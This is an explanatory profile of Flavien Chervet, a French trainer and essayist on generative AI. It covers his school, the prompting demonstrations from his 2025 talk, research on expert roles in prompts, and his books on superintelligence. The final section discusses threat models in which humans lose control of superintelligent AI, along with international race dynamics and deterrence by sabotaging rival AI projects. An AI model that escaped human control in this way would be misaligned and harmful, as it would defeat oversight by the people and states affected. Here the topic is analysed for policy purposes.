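# Flavien Chervet: French essayist, trainer and speaker on generative AI

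## Who is Flavien Chervet, and how did they come to work on generative AI?

Flavien Chervet (born 1993) is a French author, speaker and entrepreneur who writes and teaches about generative AI, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Chervet's work includes a manual for writing requests to AI systems, conference talks, and AI meetups in Paris and Lyon. Chervet also co-founded the International Research Institute for Innovation and Growth (IRIIG), a school in Lyon.

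In *Intelligences numériques*, an October 2025 talk, Chervet listed four books, all from the Grenoble publisher Éditions Nullius in Verba (NIV): *Hypercréation* (2023), an essay on AI and creativity; *Hyperprompt* (2024), a manual; *Hyperarme* (2025), an essay on the geopolitics of AI; and *HELO* (2025), a comic about the arrival of superintelligence. Much of the public information about Chervet is self-reported in this way, so its source matters.

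### Four terms

Generative AI systems use patterns learned in training to produce new text, images, sound or code in response to a request. *Le guide de l'IA générative* (De Sousa Cardoso and Parise, 2023), a French handbook for people at work, contrasts them with earlier AI that only classified or analysed data.

It is built on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then used for many different tasks. Most of that data doesn't have to be labeled by hand. A language model, for instance, can learn by predicting the next word in ordinary text, since the text itself contains the right answer. De Sousa Cardoso and Parise remark that even experts are surprised by the range of tasks this general training makes possible.

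A prompt is the written request that a user gives to such a system, and prompting is the practice of composing these requests. *Tutoriel Prompt* (2025), from the Académie de Bordeaux, the regional education authority, similarly defines a prompt as an instruction in natural language, meaning ordinary French or English rather than computer code. It advises against requests that are too short, too vague or too wordy, and says there is no need to be polite.

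Two of Chervet's four books are about superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed the best humans in almost every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in his bestseller *Superintelligence* how people could make sure such machines would not prove hostile to humanity's survival.

### IRIIG

Chervet's path to generative AI can be traced only from IRIIG, where Chervet claims the titles of co-founder and innovation director. The French defence ministry's library record for Chervet's *Hyperarme* (2025) gives a birth year, but neither it nor the biographical slide at the end of Chervet's talk covers education, early work on creativity and innovation, or the reason for the turn to AI.

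Chervet did not found the school alone. A short profile reproduced by Motherbase, a company directory, names Stephan Galy as IRIIG's founder and lists design thinking and entrepreneurship among Galy's interests. The profile does not rule out co-founders, so the two accounts can both be true. Neither Galy's profile nor Chervet's slide mentions both of them, so the division of the founding work is unclear.

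The opening date is also uncertain. Motherbase's entry for IRIIG is at least six and a half years old, so the school existed by mid-2020, though perhaps only as a registered company. Motherbase estimates its staff at 43 but gives size brackets ranging from 11–50 to 501–1,000 people, so the estimate deserves little weight.

There is more to go on about the teaching, all of it in IRIIG's own promotional words. The school presents itself as devoted entirely to managing innovation and "impact", a word that in this setting usually means social and environmental effects. The subjects in its Motherbase entry include:

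- starting a business, and intrapreneurship, which means launching new projects from inside an existing company;
- design thinking, a method that starts from users' needs and works through quick prototypes, and the design of user experience;
- growth hacking, the search for cheap and fast ways to win customers;
- project management, business models, sustainable development and corporate responsibility.

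AI is not on that list, so by its own description the school did not start out as a place for studying AI. It may well have added the subject to its courses since.

IRIIG says it teaches mainly by experiment and "learning by doing". According to the school's description in *IRIIG*, a page on the site of the transport and mobility business cluster CARA, students get individual support in the "6Cs": creativity, critical thinking, communication, cooperation, confidence and courage. On the partner page for the 2023 Transition Forum, IRIIG calls learning to learn the only skill that does not perish and makes it the basis of its teaching. It also describes its campus as a "third place", a shared space where students mix with entrepreneurs and technology companies, and itself as an incubator of talent and an accelerator of innovation.

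IRIIG's claim to be the first school "100% dedicated" to innovation management appears in nearly the same words on all three sites. It is a single claim by IRIIG, copied twice, and none of the sites includes a comparison with other schools. The descriptions also don't explain what an innovation director does there, so Chervet may design courses, teach them, advise companies or do all three.

### The turn to generative AI

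The earliest dated evidence of Chervet's work on AI is from 2023. *Hypercréation* came out that year, as did the first volumes of *Les Artifices de la Création*, an NIV book series that Chervet coordinates, according to the library record for *Hyperarme*. That autumn, De Sousa Cardoso and Parise named Chervet in print as an expert. Chervet may have started working on AI well before 2023, since a book takes time to write.

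It was a good moment for someone who could explain the technology. De Sousa Cardoso and Parise report that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in 60 days, compared with 270 for TikTok and 900 for Instagram. They also cite a 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos, which asked people in various countries whether AI products had more advantages than drawbacks. France came last. They see some healthy critical sense in that result, and possibly also a poor understanding of what AI is and does. Their own handbook was an attempt to meet the need for explanation.

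Chervet's first book links AI to creativity, which fits a job in innovation at a school that puts creativity first among its six abilities. It is plausible that Chervet was teaching innovation, discovered ChatGPT and changed course, but Chervet's slide gives no dates for any of the roles, so even the order of events is a guess.

### The roles of October 2025

Chervet's self-description on the closing slide of *Intelligences numériques* is "philo-poète expert de l'IA" (philosopher-poet and AI expert), along with lecturer, entrepreneur and author. Chervet founded Studio Entremondes, is co-founder and innovation director of IRIIG, leads AI meetups in Paris and Lyon, and is also a poet and digital artist.

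Studio Entremondes, whose name means roughly "between worlds", is the most obscure of these. Chervet's slide links to the four books, the school and both meetups, but not to the studio, and it doesn't describe the studio's business, staff or clients. The studio could be a company with employees or a trading name for Chervet's own talks and art.

Meetups are gatherings for people who share an interest, usually arranged through the website Meetup. Chervet calls the Paris group "IA Générale", or general AI, and the Lyon group "IA Lyon". One of the two groups' pages has "prompting" in its address, and the order of the links suggests that it is the Paris page. If so, the group may have started with prompting and widened its scope later. Leading such a group takes organising and a following of some size, but no institution appoints the leader.

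The slide lists the poetry and digital art in one line, with no titles or exhibitions. It omits the series at NIV, although that is the only role that a library catalogue supports.

This describes Chervet's situation as of October 2025. Chervet may have left some of these posts or taken up others since, so readers who need current information in late 2026 will need to check each one.

### Recognition by others

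The clearest outside recognition of Chervet is in the acknowledgements of *Le guide de l'IA générative*, which the Belgian publisher De Boeck Supérieur released in October 2023. De Sousa Cardoso and Parise thank him, Giada Pistilli and Fabien Zaccari as outside experts with whom they compared views. Chervet did not write the acknowledgement and does not cite it on the slide, so it is stronger evidence than another line of biography. It appeared about a year before *Hyperprompt*, in a handbook with a full chapter on prompting.

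But writers give acknowledgements partly out of courtesy, and these two do not specify what Chervet contributed or whether they followed the advice. At least one of them, Cyril de Sousa Cardoso, does work much like Chervet's. EuroSIMA's speaker biography, *Cyril de Sousa Cardoso*, describes an essayist and lecturer on creativity, innovation and new technologies who teaches at several schools and whose company helps businesses and local authorities use AI. De Sousa Cardoso published books on innovation in 2017, data in 2020 and generative AI in 2023. The thanks therefore show that a peer on the French training and lecture circuit took Chervet seriously by 2023, but they are not evidence of standing among AI researchers.

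The defence ministry's catalogue entry for *Hyperarme* is weaker evidence of recognition, because libraries catalogue many books they don't endorse. It confirms that Chervet wrote the book and that it runs to 322 pages, and it files the book under international cooperation and the military uses of AI. (The title line misspells his name as "Charvet", which is useful to know when searching.) The entry also weakens publication as evidence of recognition, because *Hyperarme* appeared in the series that Chervet coordinates. Its inclusion there doesn't show that an independent editor judged it worth publishing.

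## What does Chervet teach about prompting and creativity?

Chervet has written an essay on creativity, *Hypercréation* (2023), and a manual on prompting, *Hyperprompt* (2024). On the closing slide of *Intelligences numériques*, Chervet calls the manual the French "reference" on prompting, but this description doesn't show that other people rely on it.

*Hyperprompt* competes with other French prompting advice. De Sousa Cardoso and Parise had already devoted a chapter to prompting in 2023, and Cavazza's *Le B-A BA du prompt pour maîtriser l'IA* (2025) offers beginners a set of methods with examples. France's national institute for research on agriculture, food and the environment (INRAE) also teaches its staff a recipe, which its *Notice n°3 Aller plus loin* (2026) traces to prompting courses in general. Chervet's manual may still be widely used, but these examples suggest that French prompting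 advice has several sources and no obvious single authority.

Chervet's October 2025 talk gives the clearest public view of his method because the slides reproduce the prompts in full. Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes Tourisme, the region's tourism body, hosts them on its site for professionals. Much of the talk is practical, despite the "civilisational revolution" in its subtitle. Chervet writes a job description, edits a photograph and designs a jewel.

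### A job description for a volcano park

Chervet introduces the first demonstration by claiming that prompting is a new key skill for every occupation. The demonstration starts with a one-line request for a job description to recruit an innovation project manager. The request omits the employer, town, duties and tone, so the system has to stay generic or make things up.

Chervet then rewrites it as a four-part prompt of around 160 words for the human resources director of Vulcania, a volcano theme park near Clermont-Ferrand.

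| Part | What Chervet writes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The system is an expert in human resources and employer branding, who writes clear, original job descriptions with humour and catchy sentences | A style |
| Context | Vulcania is recruiting in Clermont-Ferrand. The person must be creative, experienced and familiar with generative AI, and will create new activities and speed up the staff's digital transition | Facts that the system could not guess |
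| Task | Propose a job description for this profile | The thing to produce |
| Method | Take information and vocabulary from a page on Vulcania's site, use a surprising metaphor, add humour and be very complete | Source material and rules for the writing |

The task repeats the original request almost word for word and takes up nine of the 160 words. The rest is the kind of briefing a director might give a recruitment agency.

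The context is probably the most important part, because no system could otherwise infer that Vulcania wants somebody to invent visitor activities as well as help colleagues with digital tools. The method also links to the park's policy on social and environmental responsibility, so that the advertisement can use the employer's own language. This only works if the system can open web pages. Otherwise, it may make up plausible values and attribute them to the park.

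The role partly overlaps with the method. Its second and third sentences specify originality, humour and a strong hook, and the method repeats the first two. Most of the role therefore consists of style instructions phrased as a description of a person, so a user could delete "you are an expert" and keep nearly all of the content.

The prompt also omits the salary, type of contract and start date, which candidates usually want to know, and sets no length or layout. The instruction to be "very complete" makes the system likely to invent the missing facts. Anyone copying the example should add them or tell the system to leave blanks.

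Chervet's structure is close to a standard French one that Cavazza describes, built from context, role, action, format and tone. INRAE was still teaching the same approach in May 2026, under the name CRAFT, as the "key" to a good prompt. Chervet's version is weaker on format but adds two useful elements, the source page and the surprising metaphor. The metaphor matters because a request for originality alone doesn't specify what counts as original, whereas a reader can check the result for a metaphor.

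A much shorter rewrite can also help. INRAE says that asking for an explanation of AI in five simple points for non-specialists produces a clearer and better structured answer. That prompt specifies a format and an audience but no role. INRAE also warns users not to expect a perfect answer at the first attempt. Chervet's job description stops after one prompt, so the talk covers further attempts only with the jewel.

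### From a photograph to a jewel

The two long examples are separated by a short one on image editing "within everyone's reach". Chervet asks for a hotel complex at the end of the path, perfectly integrated into the landscape. One sentence is enough because the photograph already shows the path, the light and the terrain. So the length of Chervet's prompts depends on how much information the system still lacks.

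The third demonstration is the talk's best evidence of how Chervet thinks about creative work. It has four steps and is meant to produce a unique jewel concept in five minutes.

1. **Finding ideas.** Chervet casts the system as a great jeweller, known for original pieces, and asks for four artists very far from the world of jewellery. Their styles should be colourful, graphic, pure and abstract. For each artist, the system proposes a jewel.
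2. **Making an image.** The user picks one of the concepts. The system condenses it into a single English phrase made of visual keywords, including the artist's name. A fixed ending asks for a black background, hyperrealism, fine detail and volumetric light (visible beams, as in mist). The phrase is a prompt for an image generator.
3. **Making music.** The next request is for an elegant, poetic opera with piano to accompany the jewel. The system writes one English sentence that begins with "An opera", describes a style that suits the jewel and ends with the theme of the lyrics. This sentence is a prompt for a music generator.
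4. **Building a page.** Finally, the system writes the code of a web page. The image and an audio player go on the left. On the right are the jewel's name, a poetic description that the system also writes, and a form for leaving an email address.

In the second and third steps, the output of one AI system becomes the prompt for another. Chervet doesn't need to know which English keywords produce a convincing photograph of an earring, because the language model does that translation. But the slides supply a sample sentence for each translation, which is a sound technique because an example often specifies a format more precisely than a description.

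The steps branch, though, because the music prompt draws on the jewel concept rather than on the picture. The web page prompt brings the image and the music together by file name, "bijou.png" and "musique.mp3", without describing their contents. The match between them therefore depends on the shared concept and on Chervet's own choices, such as a dark grey page that suits an image with a black background.

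The system suggests the artists, the jewels, the text and the code. The person acts roughly as an art director, setting the direction, choosing among the candidates and deciding on details as small as the 10% margins. The key step is the line "On garde le concept X" (we're keeping concept X), where X is a placeholder for the user's choice. The slide includes no advice on how to choose, although the quality of the finished work depends heavily on that decision.

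The first step is also based on the idea that originality comes from bringing together distant fields. This is a reasonable way to get past the obvious, but a prompt can't guarantee that the result is new. Chervet wants artists "never seen" in jewellery, and a language model may get this wrong. It could suggest Alexander Calder, for instance, who fits the colourful, abstract brief very well but made jewellery for decades. Anyone planning to sell the piece would have to check this and consider whether an image made with a named artist's style is too close to that artist's work.

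The result after five minutes is a presentation of a jewel. The sample keywords include gold or silver filaments and gemstone cuts, but no dimensions, weights or costs, and a jeweller would still have to work out whether anyone could make or wear the piece. In fairness, Chervet's heading describes it only as a concept.

The title of one later slide, "D'une réponse à un résultat" (from an answer to a result), describes the demonstration well, since the demonstration ends in a working page instead of a chat reply. Another later slide contains only its title, "La place de l'authenticité" (the place of authenticity), so it doesn't explain what Chervet considers authentic in a jewel made this way.

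### Does the advice hold up?

Chervet's slides show demonstrations but no measurements. A before-and-after demonstration is weak evidence because the same prompt can produce a good answer once and a poor one the next time. To account for this variation, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked each question 100 times in *Prompting Science Report 1*, a paper from the Generative AI Labs at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school. They found inconsistencies that a single run would have hidden.

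Meincke and colleagues also found that whether a model passes depends strongly on the standard used. One standard allows no errors, another allows about as many as a person would make, and a third requires only a majority of correct answers. A model that answers a question correctly in 60 of 100 runs meets the third standard but fails the first. A user who wants one lively advertisement draft can accept far less consistency than a business that sends the same prompt thousands of times.

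The most direct test of the expert role is *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), which compared 12 prompting conditions across six models on two sets of difficult questions, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Wharton's summary for managers, *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, describes these as hundreds of graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Some prompts gave the model the role of an expert in the question's subject, some an expert in a different subject, and others a layperson, a young child or a toddler.

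Expert roles did not reliably improve accuracy. Expert roles from the wrong field sometimes lowered it compared with using no role, and the low-knowledge roles often did. Basil and colleagues conclude that users should focus on instructions specific to the task.

This result partly weakens the case for the first sentence of Chervet's job description prompt, which tells the system it is "an expert". A job description has no correct answer. Vulcania needs the text to sound right, and the Wharton experiment, which used questions with correct answers, did not measure that.

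A 2026 preprint from the University of Southern California, *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, reports that expert roles improved style, structure, formatting, instruction-following and safety behaviour, according to the summary in Mean CEO's *Research*, a post on a business blog. The summary adds that these roles could also reduce accuracy in tasks that depend on memory, logic, mathematics or code. To address this, the researchers propose PRISM, a method that applies roles according to the intent of the request.

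On this evidence, Chervet uses both roles sensibly, at the start of tasks where style matters more than facts. In the jewel example, however, the later prompts refer to "this jewel", so they seem to belong to the same conversation, and the instruction to be a great jeweller would still be there when the system writes the web page. This probably does no harm because the page is simple. For a harder programming job, it would be safer to start a new conversation and paste in the description of the jewel.

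The rest of Chervet's advice has limited experimental support. Basil and colleagues recommend task-specific instructions, but their experiment varied the role, so it did not measure how much a detailed briefing helps. The case for context rests mainly on logic. However capable a system is, it can't describe the vacancy in Clermont-Ferrand unless the user supplies the details or the system can look them up.

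The findings on roles may not last as well. *Basil et al 2025* lists GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash among the models that the Wharton team tested. These are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer models might respond to roles differently. Lennart Meincke, who co-authored both Wharton reports, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why you shouldn't ask chatbots to act like an expert* that people expected a lot from roles when language models first appeared, "but it matters less today". The same article notes that guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often still encourages users to assign roles, so Chervet was in line with common advice in October 2025.

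A user can test whether a role helps with a particular task. With the Vulcania prompt, they can run it ten times with the role and ten times without, keep the style instructions in both versions, and ask a colleague to pick the best advertisements without knowing which version produced them. If the role makes no difference, the user can drop it but should keep the briefing. Writing a good briefing takes knowledge of the vacancy and of what candidates want to read, which a human resources director is likely to have already.

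## What do Chervet's books say about superintelligence?

Two books by Chervet from 2025, the essay *Hyperarme* and the comic *HELO*, are about future AI that people might no longer be able to direct, whereas his prompting advice treats AI as a tool under the direction of a human resources director or a jeweller.

### The choice in *Hyperarme*

The full title, *Hyperarme: anatomie d'une intranquillité planétaire*, means roughly "Hyperweapon: anatomy of a planetary disquiet". "Intranquillité" is a rare word that many French readers will know from the French title of Fernando Pessoa's *The Book of Disquiet*, so it suits Chervet, who describes himself as a philosopher-poet. The book is pocket-sized and has graphs, tables and a glossary, which suggests that he wrote it for general readers.

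The defence ministry's library catalogue has a short summary of the argument, probably written by the publisher, since it addresses the reader as "we". Chervet expects more than one superintelligence and sees two ways to respond. Humanity can take the Manhattan path and turn AI into the most dangerous weapon of mass destruction in history, or take the CERN path and make AI the occasion for the greatest international cooperation in history. People's control over what they have created is at stake.

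The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with British and Canadian help. It began out of fear of a German bomb but continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place about ten weeks later. Secrecy didn't preserve the American lead for long, and the Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the project, tested its own bomb in 1949.

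Twelve countries founded CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, pooling money and scientists for research that none could easily afford alone. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available.

### From rivalry to loss of control

The summary gives no date for superintelligence and no reason to expect it. The only hint in Chervet's October 2025 talk is a slide headed "La musique s'accélère" (the music is speeding up). This may refer to the pace of AI progress, but the slide has no other text and comes soon after the opera demonstration, so it may be partly a joke.

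The summary also omits the link between rivalry and control. The usual argument is that if two countries each expect the winner to dominate the loser, both have a reason to skip safety tests that take months. Secrecy then keeps outside scientists from finding faults. Even if the leading country sees a warning sign, it may not dare to stop, because it can't tell whether its rival has stopped too. The Manhattan Project fits part of this argument, since it continued after the threat that had justified it was gone. Chervet may well reason this way, but the summary gives only his conclusion.

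The word "weapon" suggests that the danger is what an owner does with the AI, whereas the summary's last sentence is about an AI that nobody controls. Sharing the technology among many countries could prevent one of them from using it against the others, but it would not by itself make the AI controllable. Cooperation would help with control only indirectly, by removing the pressure to hurry and letting more scientists check the work.

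Much also depends on what the cooperative body would do, which the summary doesn't specify. CERN's example suggests a shared laboratory with international staff. If that laboratory only studied safety while companies kept building their own systems, governments would give up very little. If it were the only place allowed to build the most powerful AI, the United States and China would have to stop their leading companies from competing with it. This would do much more to end a race but would be far harder to negotiate.

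### Objections to the CERN path

Rivals might refuse to join, or join and cheat. The United States proposed something similar after the Manhattan Project, for which the Manhattan path is named. Its 1946 Baruch Plan would have placed atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it. CERN had an easier task, because particle physics offered its members little immediate military or commercial advantage. Even so, CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine.

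CERN also has no power to inspect laboratories elsewhere or to stop anyone from building a collider. A treaty on superintelligence would need such powers, so the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, might be a better model for enforcement. Large data centres would be somewhat easier for AI inspectors to find because of their size and power consumption. But inspectors couldn't tell from the outside what a data centre is computing, and a finished model is a set of files that someone can copy.

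A shared laboratory could also make matters worse. It would bring together the best researchers and the most computing power, so it might reach superintelligence sooner than any single country would have. It would be an obvious target for spies, and whoever controlled its board would have extraordinary power. If it were as open as CERN, publishing the design of a dangerous system would give it to everyone outside the agreement. Keeping results secret would avoid this, but would make the laboratory more like the Manhattan Project.

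Some researchers doubt that superintelligence is near. If they are right, a warning that it is "arriving" may push governments into a bad agreement or distract them from the harm that existing AI does. That doesn't mean governments should wait, because an international laboratory can take years to set up. The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in December 1949, and CERN was founded almost five years later, even without a serious rival trying to prevent it. If superintelligence is near, following the CERN path is more urgent but less practical, and there may not be time to complete it.

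The choice is also too narrow, at least as the summary presents it. Humanity builds superintelligence on both paths, and the summary doesn't mention agreeing not to build it, or to wait until people know how to control it. Neither historical model has an obvious place for private companies, which now develop most of the leading systems. The summary doesn't answer any of these objections, though the 322-page book may.

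### Deterrence instead of a shared laboratory

Others besides Chervet rejected the Manhattan path. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, published the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. According to Fortune (2025), they warned that treating the AI race like the Manhattan Project could backfire, and proposed deterrence, transparency and international cooperation.

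AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains the case for deterrence. A state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and everyone's security, including its own, if it loses control. Its rivals are in danger either way, so they have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, for example with cyberattacks. The threat of sabotage might be enough to stop a state from trying.

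Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks first because each expects retaliation. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, but sabotage under MAIM has to come before the rival finishes its system, so a government that misjudges the timing could attack a harmless data centre or act too late.

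Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics of MAIM by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They expect that threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and they see the useful work as making the situation more stable. Deterrence deals with unwilling rivals better than the CERN path does, because it doesn't require them to join anything. It is weaker as a long-term plan, because it can delay superintelligence but doesn't settle who should eventually build it or how they would control it.

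The argument for MAIM also raises a problem for a shared laboratory. If a CERN for AI left out a major power such as China, that country would still face either a rival's victory or a loss of control, and would have the same reason for sabotage as it would against a national project. Including every major power would remove the fear of a rival's victory, but not the fear of losing control. The two proposals could work together, because the threat of sabotage would make a national project less attractive and a joint one more so.

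By late 2026 no treaty had placed superintelligence under international control. The United States and China had both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised cooperation on the risks but set no binding limits.

### *HELO*

Chervet describes *HELO* as a "BD de prospective" (a futures studies comic) about the arrival of superintelligences. Futures studies explores possible futures to help people make decisions now, so the label presents the story as a serious scenario as well as entertainment. His description, like the summary of *Hyperarme*, refers to superintelligences in the plural.

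The comic *HELO* has its own slide near the end of the October 2025 talk, with an invitation to "join the adventure" on its website. Chervet's other books share the next slide, so *HELO* was probably the one Chervet most wanted to promote at the time. The slides don't describe its plot or characters, give its length, or credit an illustrator or co-writer. Chervet is also a digital artist and could have made the pictures, but others may have worked on them without being credited on the slides.

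A comic like *HELO* can reach people who would never open an essay on geopolitics. But it needs specific characters and events, and these can mislead readers, because a detailed story often feels more likely than a vague one even though each added detail makes it less likely. Readers can take *HELO* as one possible future rather than a forecast.

### The publisher and the series

NIV (Nullius in Verba) publishes both books. *Hyperarme* belongs to Les Artifices de la Création, a series that Chervet himself coordinates. It is numbered A3.5, so it may be an extra volume between the third and the fourth.

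Chervet may have had a say in accepting the book, and the summary probably came from the publisher, so neither the book's publication nor the summary shows that independent readers found the argument convincing. Reviews by specialists in arms control or AI safety would be much better evidence, especially if they discussed how to make rivals comply.
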